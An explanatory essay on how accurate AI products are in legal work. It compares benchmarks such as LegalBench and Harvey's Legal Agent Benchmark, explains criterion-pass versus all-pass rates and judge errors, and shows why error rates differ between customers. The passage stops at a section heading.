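# The reliability of AI in legal work, and why accuracy near 90 percent often falls short

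## What legal AI products do and how their accuracy is reported

Legal AI products are programs that do parts of a lawyer's work, such as looking up the law, reading contracts, sorting evidence and drafting documents. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast body of text to continue a passage piece by piece, which lets it answer questions or write memos on request. The main customers are law firms and companies' legal departments. The companies Harvey and Legora specialise in these products. Thomson Reuters, which publishes the legal database Westlaw, sells CoCounsel Legal, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launched Astra for Law in September 2026.

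The models inside these products now get about nine in ten answers right on some well-known tests. Lawyers still read the output before relying on it, partly because their professional duties require it and partly because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. How much checking they still need to do at that score depends on the work and on what the test measures.

### Four kinds of legal work

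Legal research means finding out what the law says about a set of facts. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a woman sues a manufacturer in a US federal court. To decide whether it may hear the case, the court needs to know which state is the company's "principal place of business". The company sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. A lawyer has to know, or find, *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*. In that case the Supreme Court held that the phrase means the place where the senior officers direct the business, so the answer is California. Most real questions are harder, because the lawyer must also check that a decision is still good law and reconcile it with conflicting statutes and cases.

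Contract review is a large part of buying a company. The buyer's lawyers read the target's contracts for terms that the sale would trigger, especially change-of-control clauses, which may let the other party leave or renegotiate once the company has a new owner. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a test assignment about a fictional $458 million purchase of Crestview Software Solutions. The data room (the shared folder of the target's papers) holds eight important contracts among other documents that may or may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. From a short instruction, the software has to work out which files are relevant, find the clauses, rate each risk and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The memo must cover, among other things, an exclusive licence that becomes non-exclusive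 after the sale.

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. If an employee sues over a dismissal and the employer holds 10,000 emails that might be relevant, someone has to decide which are relevant and must be handed over, and which are confidential exchanges with lawyers and may be withheld. Software can label every email, and lawyers then read some or all of them.

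Drafting ranges from letters to court briefs. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a client who has just received a complaint accusing it of breaking antitrust law. The complaint is the only document available, and the software must pick out the important facts, research the law on each claim and possible defence, and write a memo the client can follow. Drafting also includes changing existing text. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) describes a tool at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that compares a new deal with the firm's negotiating playbooks and selected precedents, then proposes redlines (marked changes to the wording).

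### How a product works

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. Its training data does not include the client's files and stops at some date. The model also generates likely text even when it lacks the facts, so it can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that does not exist. A statement that is false or that its cited source does not support is called a hallucination. The Law Gazette (2026) reported that by 9 June 2026 a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin held 1,598 court cases involving hallucinated material, most of which included invented case law.

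Retrieval is the usual remedy. Before the model answers, a search program looks through a collection of texts (court decisions, statutes, the client's own contracts) and copies passages that seem to match into the model's input. The model then writes from those passages and cites them. Astra for Law is a clear example because, as Riley explains, it uses an existing model. OpenAI added instructions for legal analysis and a search index to its general model, GPT-6 Astra. The index reaches US cases, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions across more than 230 million web addresses. The parts of a product can also come from different companies. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) names Harvey and Legora among the customers that will build on Astra for Law.

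Retrieval does not eliminate hallucination, because the search may miss the right case or the model may misread the passage it is given. Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that commercial legal tools that use retrieval hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. Today's products run on newer models, so this range is a poor guide to their current rate.

The more recent products are agents, which run a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a search, the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it chooses to stop. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple agent to test thirteen models on questions of US law. The agent has five tools. The first three let it search the web, search court decisions, and fetch and read any other web page. The fourth answers questions about documents the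 agent has already stored, so it can use an opinion too long for the model to process at once. The fifth submits the answer. Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer in the study, averaged about 29 tool calls per question.

With the tools, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4 percent of the available marks, compared with 63.0 percent when it had to answer in one go without them. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the advantage of the strongest models comes from finding and reading legal sources rather than from remembered law. A product's accuracy therefore depends on the sources its search can reach and the state of the customer's files, as well as on the model. When a task takes many steps, a mistake in the early research can also pass into the analysis and then into the draft.

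### How testers measure accuracy

Accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share of answers that are right. It can be very misleading for sorting tasks. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 emails in the earlier example are relevant. The software marks 600 emails as relevant, and 450 of them are. It has missed 50 relevant emails and wrongly marked 150 others, so it is right about 9,800 emails and its accuracy is 98 percent. A program that marked nothing would still be right about 9,500 emails, for an accuracy of 95 percent.

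Two other measures distinguish these programs. Recall is the share of relevant items that a program marks, and precision is the share of marked items that are relevant. The program that marked 600 items found 450 of the 500 relevant ones, so its recall is 90 percent and its precision is 75 percent. The program that marks nothing has a recall of zero. Guha and colleagues address the same problem with balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on each class of item. By that measure, the program that marked 600 items scores about 94 percent and the one that marks nothing scores 50 percent.

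A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a known standard for a correct answer, which testers can use to compare systems. Where the answer is "yes" or "no", a computer checks it against a key. For a memo, experts first write or agree on a gold answer, which testers use to score the output. The experts often break this down into a rubric, a list of separate points that the work must get right. The practising attorneys who wrote the questions for Drozdov and colleagues spent about four hours on each. Their gold answers average 536 words and their rubrics about nine points, compared with 57 points in the rubric for the Crestview memo.

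Lawyers are too expensive to grade thousands of such answers, so the grader is usually a model judge, a language model that passes or fails each answer on each point of a rubric. Drozdov and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.4, against three attorneys on 341 rubric points. It agreed with the majority of the attorneys 87.4 percent of the time, and the comparable figure for the attorneys themselves was 83.4 percent. The judge is therefore about as consistent as a human grader, but it disagrees with the attorneys about as often as a 90 percent accurate product gets an answer wrong. It wrongly passed points about as often as it wrongly failed them, so many of these errors cancel out in an average over many questions, though not in the grade of a single memo.

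### Where "about 90 percent" comes from

Accuracy figures from real client work hardly exist, which the Law Gazette attributes to the material being confidential. The available figures come from benchmarks. One of the best known is LegalBench, which Guha and colleagues published in 2023. It consists of 162 small tasks, each with its own set of questions. The model chooses between two answers, typically yes or no, in 112 of the tasks, and from multiple choices in 35. Only seven require the model to write a free-form answer. In one task, the model reads a description of a piece of evidence and decides whether it is hearsay. In another, it reads a single contract clause and decides whether the clause gives a party the right to audit the other's books.

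When Guha and colleagues ran the tests in 2023, GPT-4 was the strongest model overall, with averages ranging from 59.2 percent on recalling legal rules to 89.9 percent on reaching the right outcome under a rule. The testing company Vals AI has tracked scores since then. Its *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* showed Claude Fable 5 in first place on 1 October 2026 with 88.56 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 88.51 and Gemini 4 Argon at 88.30. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 86.02. The top score has thus risen by about two and a half points in more than a year, despite rapid progress elsewhere in AI. Some of the remaining eleven points may be due to errors in the answer key rather than by the models.

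The 90 percent figure also comes from BigLaw Bench, Harvey's own test. *GPT-5 Tops Harvey’s BigLaw Bench Eval* (Artificial Lawyer, 2025) reports a score of 89.22 percent for GPT-5, and *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (Harvey, 2026) reports that general models rose from 60 to 90 percent between the GPT-4o and GPT-5 generations. The resemblance to the LegalBench number is a coincidence. BigLaw Bench grades the quality of written answers against a rubric, whereas LegalBench mostly counts short answers that match a key. Harvey also sells products that run on the models it grades, and it describes the benchmark as a source of insight into how models behave rather than of answers about specific outcomes.

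Neither number measures the chance that a finished memo is right, and the LegalBench number is especially far from doing so. In LegalBench tasks, the model is given the relevant passage and sometimes the rule as well. Many of the clause questions come from an older collection in which software had to find clauses inside long contracts. Because most models of the time could take in only a few pages, Guha and colleagues cut the contracts up and kept only the question of what type a given clause is. In the Crestview assignment, finding the clause is a large part of the work.

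A memo also has to combine steps that LegalBench tests one at a time: spotting the issue, finding the rule, applying it and reaching a conclusion. A right conclusion can rest on bad reasoning, which matters because a client who pays for a memo is paying mostly for the explanation. Guha and colleagues measured both for one group of tasks. GPT-4 averaged 89.9 percent on the outcome, but a person with legal training found that only 82.2 percent of its explanations were free of errors and only 79.7 percent contained any real analysis.

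Yes-or-no questions cannot test whether a system leaves out an issue or cites a real case for a claim the case does not support. LegalBench also excludes questions on which reasonable lawyers differ, which are often the reason a client asks for advice. Alexander (2026), in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*, describes a consistent gap between results on traditional benchmarks and results on real legal work. Thomson Reuters has an interest in this claim because it has a rival benchmark to promote, but Guha and colleagues list several of the same limits themselves.

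### The last mile

The gap between a legal AI product that is usually right and one whose output can be used in real legal work is currently large. In autumn 2026, the best agents got every required point right on about 56 percent of the open research questions in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* and on about a quarter of Harvey's longer assignments. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) offers this result as one possible reason why companies have not moved more legal work in-house.

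Anyone deciding whether to use a legal AI product faces three questions about the gap between 90 percent accuracy and the accuracy legal work requires. Why does the same software reach 90 percent for one customer and a noticeably different figure for another? Why are the remaining errors so slow to fix, when models came most of the way within a few years? And is the gap closed in practice by better models, tests on the customer's own documents, lawyers who read the output, or keeping some work away from the software?

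## Correct points and correct pieces of work

A grader who scores memos against a rubric can report the result in two ways. The criterion pass rate is the share of all points that the work gets right. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks in which every point is right. Suppose a product writes ten memos with 60 points each. If five memos are perfect and five miss two points each, the product gets 590 of 600 points right, so its criterion pass rate is 98.3 percent and its all-pass rate is 50 percent. If one memo misses ten points and the other nine are perfect, the criterion pass rate is still 98.3 percent, but the all-pass rate is 90 percent. The gap between the rates depends on how many points each task has and on whether the errors are concentrated in a few tasks.

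### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Testers have measured both rates on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), the source of the Crestview assignment. When Grupen and colleagues released it in May 2026, it had 1,250 public tasks from 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 rubric points. Harvey created the tasks by splitting real client matters into jobs a law firm would give a junior lawyer. Each task consists of a short instruction (fifty words on average), a fixed set of files and a document to produce.

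*Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) later added 500 tasks on negotiating contracts to the benchmark. In one, the other side has sent back a services agreement with new demands. The software must decide which demands to accept, negotiate, reject or escalate, then write the next redline and an internal list of open issues. The public collection now has 1,749 tasks and more than 100,000 points, according to the *Harvey LAB* leaderboard from Mercor, a company that evaluates AI models.

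The 57 points in the Crestview rubric cover nine legal issues, with four to nine points each. The points for an issue typically cover the facts, how severe the risk is, how much money is at stake and what the client should do. Some points are simple, such as noticing that the exclusive licence becomes non-exclusive. Others require work across the whole data room, such as adding up the total financial exposure or reconciling contracts that define a change of control differently.

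Anyone can download the public tasks with their rubrics, so a developer could train a model on the answers. Harvey therefore keeps a separate private set of 120 tasks. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results for 44 models on that set as of 19 November 2026. Each model worked as an agent that could read, search and edit files and run commands, but had no internet access. Two model judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded every document separately. A judge counts a task as complete only if the work passes every point, and the final score is the average of the two judges' all-pass rates.

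Gemini 4 Argon came first, getting 96.3 percent of the points right and completing 27.1 percent of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra got 94.6 percent of the points right and completed 16.3 percent of the tasks. The table shows these two models and three that scored between them. Its last column gives the all-pass rate each model would have if its errors were independent and every task had 60 points, as explained below.

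| Model | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate | All-pass rate if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | 10% |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% | 9% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.3% | 19.6% | 6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% | 4% |

The exact ranking at the top means little, because a score near 27 percent on only 120 tasks has a standard error of about four percentage points, and the second-placed model, Muse Ember, scored 25.0 percent. But the gap between the rate of correct points and the rate of correct pieces of work is far too large to be due to chance, and it appears for every model in the table.

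Earlier results were much lower. In May 2026, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with an all-pass rate of 7.1 percent, while GPT-5.5 completed 2.1 percent of tasks. In July, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the private tasks with its own software and a single judge. Its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first, with 93.6 percent of the points earned and 14.2 percent of the tasks completed. Three other models earned between 90 and 91.1 percent of the points but completed only 5.0 to 7.5 percent of the tasks.

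These results do not show a single trend because the testers changed the test between runs. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 points that no answer could satisfy and replaced a source document that did not match its task. Vals AI fixed a bug that had hidden tracked changes from the judges, a serious problem when the task is to write a redline. Its software also now compresses a long working history instead of ending the run as a failure. The criterion pass rate used to count a point only if both judges passed it, but now averages the two judges, which gives a higher figure. The models have improved since May, but part of the rise from 7.1 to 27.1 percent comes from repairs to the test.

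### Why the two rates are so far apart

If a product gets each point right with probability *p*, and errors on different points are independent, the chance that it gets all *n* points right is *pⁿ*. At 90 percent accuracy per point, it gets every point right in 81 percent of tasks with two points, 35 percent of tasks with ten points, and 0.2 percent of tasks with 60 points.

*Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and software on 1,251 public LAB tasks. The rubrics for those tasks contain 74,990 points, or about 60 per task. At Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 96.3 percent of points right, the formula gives 0.963⁶⁰, so a product with independent errors would complete about 10 percent of 60-point tasks. It would need to get 98.9 percent of points right to complete half of them, and 99.8 percent to complete nine in ten.

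When accuracy is already high, small gains therefore matter much more than they seem to. GPT-6.2 Astra missed about 3.2 points per 60-point task and had an all-pass rate of 16 percent, while Gemini 4 Argon missed about 2.2 points and had an all-pass rate of 27 percent.

Gemini 4 Argon completed 27 percent of its tasks without a miss, well above the predicted 10 percent, which suggests that its errors cluster in some tasks. If it missed an average of 2.2 points per task, the tasks with any misses had about three each. Harvey's rubrics make clustering likely, because a model that overlooks one contract in the Crestview data room can lose the points for the facts, the severity rating, the exposure and the recommendation together.

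The private set could also differ from the public one in ways that would explain part of the excess. If its rubrics averaged 35 points, independent errors alone would leave 27 percent of tasks fully correct. Uneven rubric lengths would also raise the rate. Geng and Liu found public rubrics with as few as 23 points and as many as 194. At 96.3 percent accuracy per point, a task with the shortest rubric would be fully correct 42 percent of the time and one with the longest almost never, for an average of 21 percent. If the same total number of points were split equally between the two tasks, each would be fully correct less than 2 percent of the time.

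The public set gives firmer evidence that errors cluster, because its rubric lengths are known. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in the agent program Claude Code, got 82.8 percent of the points right and completed 11.8 percent of the tasks. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed only about 1 percent of the tasks, even if every rubric had been as short as the shortest one.

Clustering also means that nobody can calculate one rate from the other. Geng and Liu built Parthenon, a set of checklists, reference material and checking tools for use with an unmodified model. Adding Parthenon raised Sonnet 4.6 from 82.8 to 90.2 percent of points, which removed more than 40 percent of its misses, but the number of completed tasks rose only from 148 to 150. With Parthenon, GPT-5.5 rose from 79.8 to 89.9 percent of points, and its completed tasks rose from 47 to 137. Most of the repairs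 to Sonnet's work must have been in documents that still had other misses, or else new misses spoiled about as many documents as the repairs completed.

### Whether one missing point should fail a memo

Harvey argues for all-pass grading on the grounds that a memo covering eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful". A missed risk could change the price of the deal or force the lawyers to redo the analysis just before closing. Grupen and colleagues also say that partners and clients review important work this way and give no credit for catching only most of the issues.

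This is a good argument for failing a memo that omits a whole risk, but a weaker one for LAB's actual rule, because the rubrics also include severity ratings and formatting. Under that rule, a memo that never mentions the most dangerous contract fails, and so does a memo with a badly formatted table, even though a supervising lawyer would correct the table in a minute and could easily miss the absent contract.

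How much this matters depends on what the models get wrong. In Geng and Liu's strongest configuration, Sonnet 4.6 with Parthenon, 9.8 percent of points failed. Missing facts or parties accounted for 2.5 percentage points, wrong or missing numbers and dates for 1.7, misused legal rules for 0.8, and problems with the document's form for 0.6. Most of the classified failures therefore concerned substance. This evidence is rough, because a script sorted the failures by the judge's explanations and left about a quarter of them in an "other" category. The categories also don't separate serious errors from minor ones, since a missing date might be the deadline for a lawsuit or the date of a routine letter. Drozdov and colleagues weighted the points in their rubrics by importance and found that about 41 percent of failed answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted points. The rest failed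 only on less important ones.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, avoids this problem with a middle way between partial credit and pass or fail. The person who writes a task marks certain points as "blockers". Work that fails a blocker has its score capped, for example at 60 percent, however good the rest is, while work that fails an ordinary point loses only that point's weight. A law firm could do the same by marking the governing deadline and the change-of-control clauses as blockers and the table format as an ordinary point. In LAB, every point is in effect a blocker with a cap of zero.

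Pass-or-fail grading also hides differences between weaker systems. Four models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* earned full credit on 1.0 to 3.8 percent of their runs, too few to tell them apart. Their partial scores ranged from 32.2 to 40.0 percent, with one model clearly ahead. A simpler remedy is to count near misses. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* reports how often a model missed no points, at most one and at most two. This later version also gives no credit to work with a material hallucination.

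A rubric can also be too lenient. Thomson Reuters (2026) argues that a score built only on yes-or-no points can hide a serious failure. This is true of any grading scheme that checks only listed points, because a rubric's author cannot list every false statement a model might add. A memo can pass all 57 points and still mislead the client in a paragraph that no point covers, so the share of work that is fit to use can be lower than the all-pass rate.

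### What happens when the grader is wrong

A grader's small errors compound across many points, just as a product's do. Suppose a memo is correct on all 60 points, and the grader wrongly fails 1 percent of correct points at random. The memo then passes only 0.99⁶⁰ of the time, or about 55 percent. A product that wrote only such memos would appear to fail almost half its tasks, despite making no mistakes.

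Wrong passes only partly offset this. A single wrong fail makes a perfect memo fail, but a memo with three flaws passes only if the judge misses all three. If a judge independently overlooks each flaw one time in ten, one in a thousand such memos passes. Memos with a single flaw pass more often, but overall, random grading errors lower the all-pass rate of a strong product. They affect the criterion pass rate much less because independent errors average out over a long rubric. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a paper on training models with such scores, shows this averaging effect. Errors that consistently favor passing or failing distort both rates.

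Judges do disagree on more than 1 percent of points. In *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*, a joint project of Harvey and the software company LangChain, Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026) had several models grade the same work on 40 LAB tasks with 2,348 points. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave different verdicts on 4.3 percent of the points, or about 2.5 per task. The judges in the November run failed Gemini 4 Argon on 3.7 percent of its points, so two good judges may disagree about as often as the best model fails. The comparison is not exact, because Trivedy and colleagues graded work from a different model, Kimi K2.6, and that work may have contained more borderline points. They suggest that some points may not be worded specifically enough for models to apply them as consistently as experts would. The choice of judge also matters, since Claude Haiku 4.5 passed nearly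 half of the points that Opus 4.7 had failed.

Trivedy and colleagues compared model judges with one another rather than with lawyers, so their figures cannot show which judge was right. This is a common weakness. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, found that several benchmarks report how well their judges agree with each other but not with people, and that some report no agreement figures.

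The judge that Drozdov and colleagues checked against attorneys wrongly failed 7.0 percent of all points and wrongly passed 5.6 percent. If mistakes at that rate fell at random on a 60-point rubric, almost no memo would pass, however good. In practice, the judge reached the same overall verdict as the majority of attorneys on 86.7 percent of answers, about the same as its agreement on single points. Its mistakes evidently cluster too, although the rubrics in this study are much shorter than LAB's, so errors had less chance to compound.

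In LAB, the judges failed only 3.7 percent of Gemini 4 Argon's points, so they cannot have wrongly failed more than that. But if even a third of those fails were wrong, a fair number of the tasks marked incomplete may have been complete. Faults in the rubric can have the same effect. If the 17 impossible points that Harvey removed were all in different tasks, they made 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to complete. That would have capped every model's all-pass rate at about 86 percent, although the faulty points were only about a quarter of 1 percent of the total. An all-pass rate of 27 percent is still good evidence that the models often leave something out, but it doesn't reliably show that they do so in exactly 73 percent of tasks. As products approach perfection, the score will depend increasingly on the quality of the rubric and the judge.

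### What each rate is good for

The criterion pass rate is more useful for improving a product. It reflects partial progress, shows which kinds of points fail and changes little when a judge makes a few random mistakes. When Harvey trains a model, part of the reward is the fraction of rubric points that the work satisfies. The rate also gives a rough idea of how much correction a draft will need. On a 60-point memo, a product at 90 percent leaves about six points to fix, and one at 96.3 percent leaves about two.

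The all-pass rate is the better guide to whether work could go out without correction. Grupen and colleagues defend it as the best way to tell which agents are ready to do legal work autonomously. But the rate is a poor measure of how useful a draft is to a lawyer who will read it anyway, since a memo with one gap and a memo with thirty both score zero.

A lawyer cannot tell from either rate which memos are faulty or which points in them are wrong. A lawyer who receives a 60-point memo from a product with Gemini 4 Argon's scores can expect about two mistakes, with roughly a one in four chance that there are none. To find any mistakes, the lawyer has to check all 60 points and look for anything missing that belongs in the memo.

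## Why the same product errs at different rates for different customers

A benchmark score is an average over documents and questions that the tester chose. A customer uses the same software on different documents and questions, so the customer's error rate can be much higher or lower than the benchmark's.

### The document mix

Suppose a customer's work consists of several kinds of document, and the product has a particular error rate on each kind. The customer's overall error rate is the sum, over all the kinds, of each kind's share of the work times the error rate on that kind:

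*E* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ

The shares *w* add up to 1 and make up the customer's document mix. The same formula works for kinds of question.

In a hypothetical example, a contract review product gives wrong answers to 4 percent of questions about clean, standard contracts and 25 percent of questions about scanned contracts with many amendments. In the vendor's test set, 70 percent of the questions are of the first kind and 30 percent are of the second. The product's error rate on the test set is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 25 = 10.3 percent, so the vendor advertises 89.7 percent accuracy.

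| | Clean, standard | Scanned, much amended | Error rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test set | 70% | 30% | 10.3% | 89.7% |
| Software company using its own templates | 90% | 10% | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| Manufacturer with decades of supply contracts | 40% | 60% | 16.6% | 83.4% |

The manufacturer gets 2.7 times as many errors per question as the software company, although both use the same product and the vendor reported its figure honestly.

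The mix of contracts can also affect which product is better for a customer. Suppose a rival product errs on 8 percent of questions about clean contracts and 15 percent of questions about scanned ones. Its error rate on the vendor's test set is 10.1 percent, nearly the same as the first product's. But the software company would get more errors from the rival (8.7 percent instead of 6.1), and the manufacturer would get fewer (12.2 percent instead of 16.6).

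The same kind of document can also be harder for one customer than for another. The manufacturer's scans may be fainter than the vendor's, and the original product may then err on 35 percent of questions about them instead of 25. The manufacturer's accuracy would drop to 77.4 percent, which is 12.3 points below the advertised figure. The larger share of scanned contracts would by itself lower accuracy by 6.3 points, and the fainter scans would lower it by 3.0 points even with the vendor's mix of contracts. The remaining 3.0 points come from the two differences together, because the manufacturer's extra scanned contracts are also fainter.

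If the vendor publishes an error rate for each kind of document, a customer can estimate how its mix of documents affects its overall error rate by counting its files of each kind. To estimate the effect of having harder documents than the vendor's within each kind, the customer has to test the product on some of its own.

The best evidence would be one product's error rates at several customers, but few if any such figures are public. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, found that the rules and guidelines on AI in the New York court system repeatedly call for error rates that do not exist. The available studies cover particular tools at single points in time, and their methods differ too much for their results to be compared. Customers may not know their own rates either. Williams cites a 2026 survey in which 83 percent of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their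 spending on AI was working. Most of the evidence on why rates differ therefore comes from tests of general models rather than legal products.

### Scans, length and amendments

Many contracts begin as clean digital files, but the parties then print, sign and scan them. Optical character recognition (OCR) software then has to turn the image of each page back into text. *Expect the Unexpected* (2025), a study of financial filings, simulates the errors that this process introduces. According to *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), poor page images can lead OCR to substitute characters, break up words, reorder lines and corrupt numbers, which directly affects dates, amounts of money and identifiers. If OCR turns a notice period of 30 days into 80 days, a language model that receives only the text will treat 80 days as correct.

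Some newer models read the page image directly. *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025) compares small models of this type with conventional OCR on 60 noisy ultrasound reports. The models kept numeric accuracy above 92 percent and were barely affected by image noise, while the OCR program Tesseract did worse on blurred and shadowed pages. Two products could therefore have very different error rates on the same box of old contracts, depending on how they read a page. These studies used other kinds of documents, so they don't show how large the difference would be for contracts.

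The evidence is mixed on whether models make more errors with longer text. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) removed one important clause from each of 119 recent contracts, then gave six models the rest, a short scenario and four options for what the parties had agreed. The models chose correctly 87 percent of the time, and their accuracy was unrelated to the length of the contract or of the missing clause. By contrast, *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models did worse on longer clauses. Instead of choosing among options, its models had to return the whole relevant passage, which is harder when the passage is long. Contract length may also matter more in products that retrieve only a few passages, because they can miss a definition 80 pages away that changes what a clause means.

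Amendments create a different problem. Suppose a services agreement caps the supplier's liability at $1 million. The second amendment raises the cap to $3 million, and the fourth replaces the liability section but keeps a definition from the second. Software that finds the original clause can quote it word for word and still give the wrong cap. To get the current cap, it has to find every amendment, put them in order and work out which words are still in force. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) calls incorporating amendments into a master contract an added challenge for language models. Published error rates for repeatedly amended contracts are hard to find, as they are for scanned contracts.

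### Common and unusual clauses

The same contract can be easy or hard depending on what the customer wants from it. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on extracting up to 26 clauses and facts from each of 24 public contracts, which lawyers had already labelled. It reports F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and equals 1 for perfect work. All six scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on naming the parties, but between 0.25 and 0.48 on the contract's annual value.

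Claude Opus 4.6 would average an F1 of 0.97 for a legal department that wanted the parties and governing law from a set of contracts. It would average 0.57 for the same company's finance department if that department wanted the annual value, payment frequency and signing date from the same contracts.

The scoring method may explain some of the low scores. Lincoln and colleagues did not convert dates or amounts to a common format, so a correct figure could count as wrong if the model wrote it in a different format. They attribute much of the remaining gap on the weakest items to definitions and matching rules. They work for Onit, a legal software company whose own model came first overall. The contracts were also relatively convenient, since they came from public filings and the researchers drew them from a pool in which a first pass had found at least 22 of the 26 items.

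Rare clauses also make error rates vary between customers. Liu and colleagues tested 19 models from around mid-2025 on 102 contracts and 41 types of clause. GPT-4.1 mini, which had the highest overall F1 at 0.644, scored around 0.9 on the governing law and the parties but near zero on uncapped liability and joint ownership of intellectual property. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current products. The pattern still matters because a company that develops technology with partners will have far more joint ownership clauses than one that mainly buys office supplies.

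*Generative Gap Filling* gives more recent evidence that unusual terms are harder. The models were right 93.6 percent of the time when the missing clause matched the default, so they must have been right less than 87 percent of the time when it didn't. A customer whose contracts follow standard forms will tend to see fewer errors than one whose lawyers negotiated every deal. The negotiated terms are also the ones a lawyer is most likely to ask about.

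### Governing law and language

The same product can perform very differently on contracts and disputes governed by different laws. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) compares performance on the labor laws of US states. In its baseline setting, scores ranged from 0.316 for Louisiana to 0.59 for neighboring Mississippi. The paper describes the size of this variation as puzzling and discusses differences in legislative process, administration and economic demand as possible causes.

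Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. *LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models or model settings on 861 law exam questions. The average score was 82.5 out of 100 on British questions, 74.0 on American, 65.7 on Australian and 60.2 on Chinese. The questions came from different exams with different formats, so these scores don't show that British law is easier for AI. *Place Matters* (2025) proposes a way round this problem based on functionalism, an approach in comparative law that compares rules by the purpose they serve.

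Accuracy also varies by area of law, though how much depends on the measure. The average all-pass rate on Legal Research Bench ranged from 44.2 percent in health law to 14.9 percent in family law. On Han and colleagues' Chinese cases, average partial-credit scores for areas with more than 20 prompts ranged only from 70.9 to 74.0. The tests differ in many ways, but all-pass grading tends to widen the gaps between areas.

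*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) shows that the language of a question also affects which jurisdiction a chatbot assumes, and that the assumption can be wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. For example, a Swiss lawyer who asks in German about a Swiss lease could get a good explanation of German law, which would be the right answer for a German lawyer asking about a German lease.

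### From exam questions to real cases

Even within one legal system, the questions on a test can differ from a customer's work. Han and colleagues built a second test to find out how well exam results carry over. They took 138 legal issues from 56 Chinese court judgments and removed the identifying details. For each issue, they wrote two prompts, one for an argument supporting the court's treatment of the issue and one for an argument against it. The model must choose the relevant legal authorities itself, without a search tool. The grader scores the relevance of the citations, compliance with the facts and instructions, and the validity of the argument.

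Models with higher exam scores generally did better on the cases. The correlation was 0.817, so differences in exam scores account for about two thirds of the variation in case scores between models. The remaining third can matter a lot to a buyer. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored almost the same on the exams (85.6 and 85.2), but on the cases GPT-5.4 Mini scored 82.9 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 73.3.

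But those case scores came from a model judge, GPT-5.5. Two practising lawyers also graded the answers to ten of the prompts, and they put Gemini 3.5 Flash ahead, 81.2 to 76.7. Across all the answers they graded, the correlation between their scores and the judge's was only 0.312, compared with 0.910 between human reviewers and the judge on exam questions. Ten prompts are too few to settle which model is better, but the disagreement shows that a ranking on real cases can depend on who grades the answers.

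### What counts as correct

The same output can have different error rates under different grading standards. While developing their rubric, Han and colleagues graded the same 200 answers with three versions of it. The average score was 76.8 points with the first version, 56.3 with a stricter one, and 71.3 with the final one. A lawyer who graded the same answers gave them an average of 75.5.

Results differed even more between two of the contract studies. Liu and colleagues found F1 scores near zero for GPT-4.1 mini on the notice period for stopping a contract from renewing. Lincoln and colleagues tested almost the same item, and five of their six models scored a perfect 1.0. Newer models and small samples probably explain part of the difference, but the scoring rules differed too. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it covered the whole passage experts had marked. Lincoln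 and colleagues accepted any answer that contained the right period or overlapped with the marked passage.

Law firms and legal departments have their own rules of this sort. One buyer's lawyers may want to see every clause that mentions a change of control, while another's want only those that require the other party's consent. A product that lists a clause requiring only notice is right for the first buyer and wrong for the second. Likewise, each company uses its own playbook to judge whether an indemnity is "standard" or a risk is "high". In the formula, a stricter definition raises the error rate for a kind of document even if the mix and the documents stay the same.

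### What users ask for, and how

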